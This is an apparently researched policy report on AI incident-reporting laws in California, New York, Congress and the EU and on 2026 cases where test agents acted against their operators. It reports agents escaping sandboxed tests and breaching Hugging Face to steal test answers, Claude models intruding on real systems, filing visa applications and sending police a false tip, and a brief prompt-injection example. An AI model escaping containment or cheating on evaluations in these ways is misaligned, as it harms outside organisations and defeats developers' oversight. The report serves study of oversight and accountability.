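When New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she announced that developers would have 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it had occurred. California allows five times as long, but the two periods may not start at the same moment. A developer that spends three weeks deciding whether suspicious behaviour amounts to a critical safety incident could still meet a deadline that runs from the decision. Tesla's late crash reports raised a similar question about when a company knows enough for the reporting period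 to begin.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, a year after California's SB 53, and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to receive the reports. That department supervises banks and insurers and is used to demanding information from large companies. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports under SB 53, mostly deals with fires, floods and earthquakes.

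The states may also find it hard to use what they learn. Arnold and Llerena criticise some state laws for restricting what agencies can share from developers' assessments of their internal models, and warn that the information will be of little use if it stays inside an agency in Illinois. The federal government is better placed to act when a model threatens national security, so a state that cannot pass on a warning may be unable to respond effectively.

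### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bipartisan bill in Congress, would replace the three state reporting rules with a federal one. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with five cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill uses the same computing threshold as California and would give developers 72 hours to report.

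As introduced, the bill defines a critical safety incident much more broadly. Unauthorised access to a model's weights would count even if nobody was hurt, and a loss of control would count without proof of injury or catastrophic risk. A model deceiving its developer would count if the deception subverted the developer's controls outside a test designed to elicit it. Developers would probably have to report the earlier case of the agent that altered its own log, and there would be a good argument for reporting the one that copied files to an outside server.

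The bill is weaker on follow-up after an incident is reported. It would require little more in a report than California does, with further details left to later regulations, and it would not give the new federal office power to demand documents. In the Cruise case, California's motor vehicle regulator learned of the dragging from another government agency, but it could then ask for the full video from Cruise, which needed its permits. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, but an incident report would not oblige anyone to consider doing so.

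Congress has not passed the FRONTIER Act. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that in late August Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and cosponsor, was pressing for a committee to take up the bill in September and for new language on containing models. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that by 17 September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor. There is no sign of a floor vote on the FRONTIER Act since then, so the state laws still stand.

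### The European Union's rules for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on developers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. The developer must track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models, and to national authorities where appropriate. It must also report possible corrective measures, which SB 53 does not expressly require.

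The act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The EU's reporting threshold is far lower than California's. A single death qualifies, even if no one lost control of the model or stole its weights. The definition also covers violations of fundamental rights, which includes nonphysical harms such as unlawful discrimination. But it still requires that harm has occurred, so an agent that escapes from a test and does no damage would not obviously qualify.

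The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, fills some of this gap. Developers can sign the code to show how they will comply with the act. Its deadlines run from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved:

| Event | Initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
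| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The second row matters most for frontier models because it covers the theft of a model even if nobody has yet used it to hurt people. The deadline for reporting a death is longer than the deadline for reporting a broken power grid, presumably because the drafters wanted the shortest deadlines where authorities could still limit the damage.

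The code also asks for much more than California's short statement. Developers should describe the chain of events, the harm, their response and, where they can, the root cause. They should send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. These later reports are valuable because developers seldom understand a complicated failure in the first few days.

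Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. A developer that has not signed must still obey the act, but "without undue delay" leaves more room to argue about timing than a five-day limit. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine general-purpose model developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum is about $300 million, or 300 times California's maximum for a single violation.

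The public would not normally see these reports either. The act requires authorities to protect confidential information and does not require the AI Office to publish individual incidents. Arnold and Llerena point out that the act does let the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with other countries under suitable agreements. American officials could therefore learn about an American company's failure from European officials before any American law had required the company to report it.

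### The separate duty for high-risk systems

Another part of the AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, defined mainly by their use. These include many systems for recruitment, remote biometric identification and access to essential services, as well as safety components of some regulated products. The hiring tools covered by New York City's audit rules and the face-scanning cameras in London would therefore generally be high-risk in the EU.

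The developer of such a system must report serious incidents to the regulator in the country where they happened. The deadline is generally 15 days after the developer becomes aware of the incident, but it is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The duty arises once the developer has established that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it.

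Deployers, such as employers or police forces, must also report serious incidents they identify, immediately informing the developer and then the relevant authorities. This could help with a problem that recurs in medical reporting, where a manufacturer never hears about a failure that hospital staff noticed. But it still relies on the deployer recognising the incident, and an employer, like the applicant, may not realise that its software has discriminated.

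The EU's requirements for high-risk AI systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for systems classed as high-risk by their use, and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The duty to report serious incidents depends on the high-risk classification, so in practice it will not apply until those dates. Until then, a recruitment tool can cause a serious incident in the EU without triggering this duty, though data protection or product safety law may require a report of some events.

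### What the US government asked for in October 2026

On 4 October 2026, President Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Within days, the task force said AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the demand as following Anthropic's disclosure that models it was testing had taken unintended actions.

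The task force held its first formal meeting a few days later. It assigned Emil Michael, a senior official in the Department of War, to work out how developers should report breaches, hacks and other incidents. When the government told companies to report immediately, it had not yet settled how they should do so. "Immediately" could also be counted from when a model acts, when someone notices or when the company confirms what happened, which can be months apart.

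The day after that meeting, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It gives more careful definitions and sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for advanced AI and includes systems that already exist.

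The guidance defines a control incident as an event in which an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that undermine limits set by its operator, whether those limits define the task or keep humans in charge. The limits can be explicit or implicit, so a developer cannot excuse an agent's break-in on the grounds that no one had prohibited it. An event can qualify even if it harms no one outside the company. A control near miss is an event that falls short of a control incident but creates a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

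The agencies list unauthorised financial transactions among their examples of control incidents. If an agent made a significant payment during a test without being asked to, that would therefore be a control incident, even if the bank returned the money the next day. If a monitor blocked the payment at the last moment, the attempt would probably count as a near miss. California would not require a report in either case unless the agent had also deceived its developer in a way that met the remaining conditions.

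An action counts as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. Suppose a hacker hides instructions in a web page, and an agent reads them and sends the hacker a password. The agencies would treat the action as instructed, so it would count as a cybersecurity incident but not as the primary cause of a control incident. The distinction is useful for research, because a model that follows the wrong person's instructions needs a different fix from one that breaks its limits unprompted. It is less useful for deciding whether a first report is due, because the developer may need days to find out whether anyone planted an instruction.

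The word "significant" is also open to interpretation. The agencies ask each organisation to set its own criteria and severity scores, and list a common approach to scoring as future work. Until a common approach exists, two developers could record the same behaviour differently, as American hospitals have done with patient harm. A company with strict criteria would then appear to have more incidents than a careless one.

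The final three practices cover coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information with the public. Hoefer notes that the guidance creates channels for telling the three agencies about incidents and near misses. The guidance is not binding, so developers can ignore these channels. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on a May meeting of more than 400 people, lists information sharing and clearer responsibilities for developers, deployers and users among the areas for future work.

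Voluntary guidance could still become legally binding through California law. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative to the state's reporting rules if the federal standards are at least substantially equivalent. A developer that chose to follow the federal document would then violate California law if it failed to meet those standards. The October guidance covers many more events than SB 53, but the office would have to decide whether the guidance's reporting practices are firm enough to count as equivalent.

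| Rule | Event covered | Deadline | Recipient | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force | Specified events causing injury, death or catastrophic damage; some deception of the developer | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours for imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority for the 24-hour notice | Anonymised yearly summary, due from 2027 |
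| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Same definition as California | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Yearly report from that office |
| FRONTIER Act, not passed | Also covers access to weights and loss of control without harm | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Commerce | Individual reports confidential |
| EU general-purpose models with systemic risk, in force | Death or serious harm to health, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No routine publication of reports |
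| EU high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Same harms as above, without the code's addition | 2 to 15 days | National regulator | No routine publication of reports |
| White House demand, October 2026 | Incidents involving developers' models | Immediately | Federal officials, through a process still in design in October | No publication rule announced |
| NIST, NSA and CISA guidance, voluntary | Control incidents and near misses, with or without harm | None that binds | The three agencies | Whatever the developer chooses to share |

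## The 2026 AI agent incidents: what was disclosed, when and to whom

California's reporting law had been in force for just over six months when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets. The state later said the breach fell below the law's reporting threshold. The public learned about it and several other incidents in 2026 from Hugging Face, AI developers, a British government institute and a lawsuit.

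### The breach of Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that it had detected a serious breach, which an autonomous AI agent had carried out from start to finish. Five days later, according to Arnold and Llerena, OpenAI disclosed that its own agents were responsible. It had been testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one, could carry out cyberattacks. For the test, it had switched off safeguards that its released models have and confined the agents to an environment without internet access. The agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test, apparently without anyone telling them to.

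OpenAI's statement was a voluntary summary. Arnold and Llerena listed questions it left open, including how OpenAI detected the breach, how quickly it warned those affected and whether it had seen similar incidents before. Outside accounts also disagree on the name of the test. Arnold and Llerena call it ExploitGym, while Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) calls it CyberGym.

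Some answers came four months later, when California sued OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack by hundreds of agents over about two and a half days. Headwaters Wire's summary of the complaint, *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), reports about 700 attacking agents and 17,600 separate actions.

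California says OpenAI claims to have learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The state also alleges that OpenAI had ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents were already outside the test environment and misusing other organisations' resources. If OpenAI did first learn of the attack from Hugging Face, a reporting deadline that runs from discovery would not have started until then.

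### Why California law did not require a report

The breach injured nobody and its known financial cost was small, so it could count as a critical safety incident under California's SB 53 only if the agents had deceived OpenAI. Arnold and Llerena went through the law's conditions for such deception one by one.

They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, because the agents had bypassed its restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen answers. But the public accounts did not show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions, and they may just have used every means available to solve the task. The exception for evaluations probably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill in a closed environment and seems not to have expected an attack on a real company.

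The condition on catastrophic risk was the hardest to meet. A break-in with little financial damage is far less severe than mass deaths or a billion-dollar loss, even though an agent that can attack a company on its own is clearly more dangerous than one that can't.

California officials also concluded that the breach did not meet the reporting threshold, Pho reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, said Governor Gavin Newsom had made a mistake in vetoing Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, and signing a narrower one.

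The officials' reading is defensible, but whether the agents deceived anyone depends on details that OpenAI had not published. Two months later the state's own attorney general accused the company of refusing to hand over such details, and also argued that a future loss of control could endanger almost anything connected to the internet. That argument is hard to reconcile with the view that the breach fell below a catastrophic-risk threshold, although a lawsuit and a reporting law apply different tests.

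Even if the breach had qualified, SB 53 would not have sped up disclosure. If OpenAI first heard about the breach on 16 July, it would have had until 31 July to report it, ten days after it disclosed the breach publicly. The report would also have been confidential and could have been very short.

The breach may more easily meet the European Union's lower threshold. But the AI Office does not have to publish the notices it receives, so OpenAI could have sent one without the public knowing.

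### What Anthropic found in its own records

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to look for similar cases. On 23 July it began searching the records of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in setting up the tests had left them connected. In the most serious case, a model got into a database containing several hundred rows of a company's live data.

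On 27 July, Anthropic notified its testing partner and tried to contact the three organisations. It told the public on 30 July, by which time it had reached two of the three. Neither had noticed the intrusion, so if Anthropic had waited for victims to complain, as OpenAI in effect did, it would probably not have heard from either.

The first search was fast but missed a set of records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff found them in August while collecting records for METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. The set contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

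Judged against the wider search, the first search caught three in four incidents. The true rate could be lower, because the same company ran both searches and used its own model to judge the results. METR's investigation should be a better check. Its agreement with Anthropic, which initially runs for eight weeks, lets it see records from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information.

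Anthropic's explanation also changed. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't behave as its developer intends. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed them to both. The models had tended to explain away evidence that the systems they were attacking were real, and had been willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. If SB 53 had applied, Anthropic would have had to report the incidents by about 8 August, when it was still giving the first explanation, and the law would not have required it to correct the report later.

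### An incident reported by the tester

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, disclosed another incident on 4 August. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended limits in nine of the institute's 43 test runs, affecting real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, as it normally did in such tests.

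SB 53 does not require outside testers to report incidents, so it would not have required this disclosure however serious the incident had been. The institute was also unusually free to publish because it is part of a government and does not sell the model. A private testing firm, by contrast, may depend on the developer for its next contract.

### Visa applications and a false tip to police

In September OpenAI disclosed six more cases of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. On 9 October Anthropic disclosed a set of less serious cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Some of these involved websites run by federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic said it had notified each agency and briefed the White House, and described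 the cases as having "minimal real-world impact".

In one case, a model was meant to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there, according to Hoefer. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) dates one to May and 19 to August. The department had processed none of them when they came to light, and said nobody had compromised its systems.

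Anthropic apparently did not catch the first application in time to prevent the rest. Detroit police likewise arrested Robert Williams months after a prosecutor had spotted the false match in Michael Oliver's case.

In the other case, a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) explains that on 18 July the model was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which was about the homicide and had a police tip form. The model wrote on the form that it might have seen someone matching the description, though the page did not describe a suspect. Anthropic had given the model a list of forbidden actions, but the list did not rule out submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide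 Tip* (2026).

Anthropic detected the tip in late September, about ten weeks after it was made, and told the police in early October, at most about two weeks later. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Most of that delay came before anyone at Anthropic knew there was something to report, so a strict deadline running from detection could have shortened only the time between detection and the report to the police.

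The police had flagged the tip as spam and did not pass it on to investigators, which is largely why the impact was small. If the tip had been more convincing or the department less careful, detectives could have pursued an innocent person.

Anthropic did not name the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, so the public had few accounts from outside the company. The police department provided one in a statement that confirmed the date and explained what had happened to the tip.

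| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the affected party knew | When the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents breach Hugging Face | July | After Hugging Face told it | Before OpenAI | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July |
| Claude models enter three organisations' systems | From April | 24 July | Two by 30 July, the third by 9 September | 30 July |
| Claude model enters a fourth organisation's systems | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September |
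| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | Late September | Early October | 9 October |

In each of the Anthropic cases in the table, detection took far longer than disclosure. The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months, then Anthropic disclosed it publicly within about six weeks of finding it. None of these cases clearly met SB 53's conditions, so the company could have waited longer or said nothing.

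### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could put the public at risk. The complaint's title page cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law but does not mention SB 53.

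The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to the office that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times during testing". The Attorney General also says that OpenAI and others have identified similar attacks since the Hugging Face breach, including some on foreign government databases holding sensitive health information, and that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

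It isn't quite right to call these 80 *undisclosed* incidents, as some coverage does. Mills (2026), in *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents*, counts the Hugging Face breach among them, and OpenAI had disclosed that in July. If the six cases from September also belong to the 80, OpenAI had made seven public:

7 ÷ 80 = about 9 per cent

This is a rough estimate based on an allegation. The six cases may not all have been losses of control, and OpenAI may have told some of the affected organisations privately, since the documents it gave the state included a few dozen messages to outsiders describing security incidents.

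The number also doesn't show how severe the incidents were. A total of 80 may be reassuringly small if OpenAI counts every attempt by an agent to open a forbidden web page, but it is alarming if OpenAI counts only attacks on other organisations. SB 53 does not define loss of control, so neither way of counting is obviously wrong, and the state says OpenAI has refused to provide the details that would show which one it used.

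California obtained the number through an investigation, which its incident reporting law does not require. Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September, according to Headwaters Wire. The state alleges that OpenAI responded mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages, and "failed to substantially comply". OpenAI may dispute that, and no court has yet ruled on any of the state's allegations.

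The state's central claim is that OpenAI told the public it tested dangerous models under strict control and constant oversight when it did not. For example, the state alleges that OpenAI never set up the continuous monitoring that its own safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, called for. If that is true, the published policy gave the state grounds for enforcement that the reporting law had not.

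California wants an injunction, the surrender of profits and an end to the alleged nuisance, as well as civil penalties of $2,500 per defendant for each violation. If a court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000.

That would be trivial for OpenAI. A court could count violations differently, for instance by treating each misleading statement as a separate violation, but an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the penalties.

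According to Mills, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The company said it was committed to addressing such behaviour. ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026) presents the claim that OpenAI endangered the public as an allegation.

OpenAI has a point that the problem is shared, since Anthropic's models also broke into real systems during tests. But that does not rebut the claims that OpenAI misdescribed its own safeguards or withheld information from an investigator. Arnold and Llerena had warned in July that, as long as reporting is voluntary, companies that volunteer information will attract more scrutiny than those that don't. OpenAI's July statement may have helped to attract the lawsuit, although Hugging Face's announcement would have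 made it difficult for OpenAI to stay silent.

### What the companies changed, and what prompted them

The 2026 disclosure with the clearest effect was OpenAI's announcement, which Anthropic, a competitor, says prompted its own July review. The timing supports this, since the review began two days later. Without the announcement, the three intrusions might have gone unnoticed for much longer. A confidential report from OpenAI to California's Office of Emergency Services would not have had the same effect, because Anthropic would not have seen it.

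Anthropic changed its testing because of what it found. Before July, it had monitored some high-risk tests in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. It stopped its cybersecurity tests on 23 July and resumed them after adding monitoring that can block an action, end the test and alert a person. It also moved its riskiest tests to more secure environments and paused some of its model training for several weeks. It asked outside testers to cut off internet access by default, check that their test environments are sealed and tell models explicitly what is off limits.

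These changes focused on cybersecurity tests and high-risk training. The model that filed the visa applications was filling in forms, not looking for ways to break into a computer, and 19 of the 20 applications date from August, after the first disclosure. Anthropic had corrected the kind of test that went wrong but had not yet dealt with the wider problem of agents acting on live websites.

In October Anthropic went further and cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. According to Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026), the measure will last until the company can guarantee control of its agents. Anthropic most likely acted because it had itself discovered the visa applications and the false tip. The police criticism probably came too late to prompt the decision, though by then Anthropic had been under public scrutiny for more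 than two months.

The UK AI Security Institute has also stopped giving models internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests. It made the change after publicly disclosing an error of its own, and there is no sign that a regulator or court pressed it to.

The reason for OpenAI's pause is harder to determine. According to Headwaters Wire's summary of the complaint, the company announced on 25 September that it was pausing training of its most capable models, and it ended the pause on 1 October. Bonta's subpoena came five days after the pause began, so it was not the cause, but California had opened its investigation sometime that month. OpenAI had also just disclosed its six further incidents. Either could have contributed, as could something the company found and did not publish.

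On the day California sued, OpenAI announced that four independent evaluators would monitor its systems during tests of unreleased models. Arranging access for four outside organisations takes longer than an afternoon, so the filing itself is unlikely to have prompted the plan. But OpenAI had known about the investigation for at least six weeks, and the prospect of a lawsuit may well have influenced the decision or its timing. The evaluators could help detect future breaches before victims do, but the announcement did not give the state the details it wanted about earlier incidents.

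## The cases compared: where reports are lost and when they change conduct

A legal duty to report is evidently neither necessary nor sufficient to change conduct. OpenAI and Anthropic changed how they test their models in 2026, although no law had clearly required them to disclose anything. Virginia law clearly required police to report their facial recognition searches, but those who made searches reported none.

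### Where each regime lost its reports

Most regimes lost information at more than one step. The table gives the step that seems to have mattered most in each case.

| Where it failed | Case | What went missing | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnoticed error | Hospitals | Harm that staff did not regard as harm | Improvements after 11 of 94 captured events |
| Unnoticed error | Ford BlueCruise | Two fatal crashes, for weeks | Nothing known |
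| Unnoticed error | Anthropic's test runs | Intrusions, for up to seven months | New monitoring; no live internet in internal tests |
| Narrow definition | Detroit police | Wrongful arrests | New rules under a court settlement |
| Narrow definition | Washington State agencies | Errors made in use | Nothing known |
| Narrow definition | OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face | A compulsory report to California | Anthropic searched its own records |
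| Third-party use | New Orleans police | Alerts from a private camera network | App alerts stopped; other channels stayed open |
| Discretion over coverage | Virginia police | Reports from all three known users | Nothing; the law expired |
| Discretion over coverage | New York City employers | Most bias audits | Some employers dropped the software |
| Withheld detail | Massachusetts police | Whether each match was right | Police began recording their searches |
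| Withheld detail | Cruise | The dragging of a pedestrian | California suspended its permits; Cruise recalled 950 cars |
| Late filing | Tesla | Prompt notice of crashes | No finding yet |
| Late filing | Medical device makers | Prompt notice of deaths and injuries | One maker searched its old records after an inspection |
| No reader with power to act | London's live cameras | An outside body that must respond to the counts | A higher threshold, for reasons the police have not given |
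| No known break | Waymo's collisions with gates | Nothing essential | Waymo recalled 1,212 cars |

In nine of the 14 failures, the information was lost before anyone had a report to file. Lateness was the main problem in only two, so a shorter deadline, such as New York's for frontier developers, would have recovered few of the missing reports.

The failures in Virginia, New Orleans and New York City have a common cause. The organisation that would have had to report also decided whether the rule applied to it, and nobody else had enough information to disagree. An employer could decide that its software did not "substantially" assist a decision, and a police department could decide that sending a photograph to Project NOLA was not a "use" of facial recognition.

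A report can also reach a regulator whose power ends at a state border. *Real Effects of Information Frictions Within Regulators*, a study of American workplace safety, found that firms caught breaking the rules in one state later broke them less often there but more often in other states. The federal safety regulator coordinates its field offices at state level, and the pattern is what we would expect if those offices did not share information. Frontier AI developers will soon report to three states, each with its own limits on sharing information.

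### How 100 errors become 16 reports

The size of the loss at each step determines which reform would help most. Suppose an AI system makes 100 errors serious enough to report, and they pass through the steps at the invented rates below.

| Step | Share that gets through | Errors left | Reports filed if this share rises by 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The error occurs | | 100 | |
| Someone notices it | 40% | 40 | 24 |
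| Someone recognises it as reportable | 50% | 20 | 22 |
| The organisation reports it | 80% | 16 | 20 |
| A person with power to act reads the report | 75% | 12 | 16 |
| Something changes | 50% | 6 | 16 |

At the starting rates, the organisation files 16 reports:

100 × 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.80 = 16.

In this example, better detection adds the most reports. Because the shares multiply, adding 20 percentage points to a step with share r multiplies the number of reports by 1 + 0.2/r, so the same increase helps most at the step with the lowest share. Raising the share of errors noticed from 40% to 60% multiplies reports by 1.5, while raising the share reported from 80% to 100% multiplies them by 1.25. Even if the organisation reported every error it recognised, 80 of the 100 would still go unreported. Heavier fines for failing to file would therefore do little here unless they also led the organisation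 to look harder for errors.

The ranking is different if the aim is change rather than reports. Raising the last share from 50 to 70 per cent adds no reports, but the number of errors that lead to a change rises from six to just over eight. Better detection would increase it only slightly more, to nine.

Hospitals provide a rough version with real numbers. In the 2018 sample, they had definitely captured 35 per cent of harm events. Of the 48 captured events with enough information to judge, they had investigated 17 and made improvements after 11. If the other captured events were similar, the share of all harm events that led to an improvement was

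0.35 × (17 ÷ 48) × (11 ÷ 17) = about 8 per cent.

Either capturing every event or investigating every event that hospitals already capture would raise that figure to about 23 per cent. According to Fierce Healthcare, hospitals gave similar reasons for not recording events and for not investigating them, such as that the event was a known complication of the treatment. Hospitals that define error narrowly can therefore miss events at both stages.

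Both calculations assume that extra errors found at one step would pass through the later steps at the usual rate. They may not, because the errors people miss tend to be less obvious. Hospitals, for example, came to record far more cases of harm without reporting many more of them to regulators.

### Why more reports can be good news

The hospital studies also show how a rising count can mislead. According to HHS OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals*, 27 per cent of Medicare patients in hospital suffered harm in October 2008. The figure for October 2018 was 25 per cent, HHS OIG found. Counting one event for each patient harmed, hospitals would have captured about 38 events per 1,000 patients in the first period and about 88 in the second. Someone who saw only those counts would think that hospitals had become more than twice as dangerous, when harm had slightly declined and hospitals had become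 better at finding it. (The second study also accepted more kinds of record, which accounts for some of the increase.)

A penalty for high incident counts would punish developers for finding more of their incidents. Suppose two AI developers each have 20 incidents a year. The first monitors its agents closely and finds and reports 18, while the second finds and reports only four. If every reported incident costs $1 million in fines, legal fees and lost customers, the first developer pays $14 million more, though both had the same number of incidents. It could save most of that by monitoring less. A newspaper ranking of developers by number of reported incidents would create the same incentive, even without a regulator.

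An organisation can also improve its figures by reclassifying events. *Using a National Representative Sample*, a study of surgical death rates, reports a sharp rise between 2006 and 2013 in the share of British hospital deaths recorded under palliative care. This coding affected how many deaths a hospital was expected to have. The study attributes the rise to hospitals adjusting their figures, although some of it could reflect real growth in palliative care. AI developers that set their own criteria for control incidents could adjust their figures in a similar way.

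### Mines and press releases

Conduct often changes after a disclosure for reasons unrelated to it. The fall in Detroit's face searches, for example, had several possible causes. A comparison group makes it easier to isolate the effect of disclosure. Researchers measure the change among organisations that had to disclose, then subtract the change among similar organisations that did not have to.

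*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) used this method on American mines. After an explosion killed 29 miners in West Virginia in April 2010, Congress required companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports. If an inspector found an imminent danger, the company had to announce it within four business days. Mine owners not registered with the SEC had neither duty.

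After Dodd-Frank, safety citations per inspection hour fell by about 11 per cent and injuries by about 13 per cent at mines with SEC-registered owners, compared with other mines. The two groups had followed similar trends in the decade before the law. Both had also responded similarly to a 2006 safety law that applied to every mine, which makes it less likely that SEC-registered owners just react more strongly to disasters. Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* includes a later abstract of the study, which reports the same findings without percentages.

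All this information was already public, because the mine safety regulator had posted inspections, violations and injuries on its website since 2000. But the site ranked only about 54,500th among American websites, and outsiders could not easily add up the records of all the mines that one company owned. The financial reports gave investors these combined records. On average, a company's share price fell by 0.41 per cent around an imminent danger announcement, and mutual funds reduced their holdings, especially funds that advertised socially responsible investment. Both reactions were stronger than when the same kind of citation appeared only on the website.

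The improvement came with a fall in productivity at coal mines, where Christensen and colleagues could measure output reliably. The fall raised labour costs by about 0.9 per cent of revenue. It may also support the result, since a mine that had only changed its paperwork would probably not have produced less coal.

Publicity about one organisation can also change how others behave. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, began issuing press releases about violators. The policy applied to fines of at least $40,000, and the releases went to local media and trade publications (Safety+Health, *‘Regulation by Shaming’*). A workplace fined $39,000 is probably much like one fined $41,000, but only the second would normally get a press release. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this cutoff to measure how the releases affected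 other workplaces. Those workplaces complied better and had fewer injuries, and OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

Johnson suggests that employers feared a costly response from their own workers. If so, the effect depends on workers hearing the news and being able to act on it. In an article on the research, the American Economic Association notes that weaker unions and struggling local newspapers could reduce the effect.

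Anthropic reacted similarly when it searched its own records after OpenAI's announcement, though this is a single case without a comparison group. An anonymised yearly total like the one California will publish is unlikely to produce either effect, because workers, investors and competitors could not learn from it which company failed or how.

### Naming the makers of face analysis software

The closest thing to a controlled test of disclosure on AI began in May 2017, when Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested how accurately products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells Face++, identified a person's gender from a photograph. The products made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. The researchers told the companies the results privately in December and named them publicly in February 2018.

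Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018, adding Amazon and Kairos, and reported the results in 2019. The error gap is the difference between a product's highest and lowest error rates among the groups tested.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Error gap, May 2017 | Error gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
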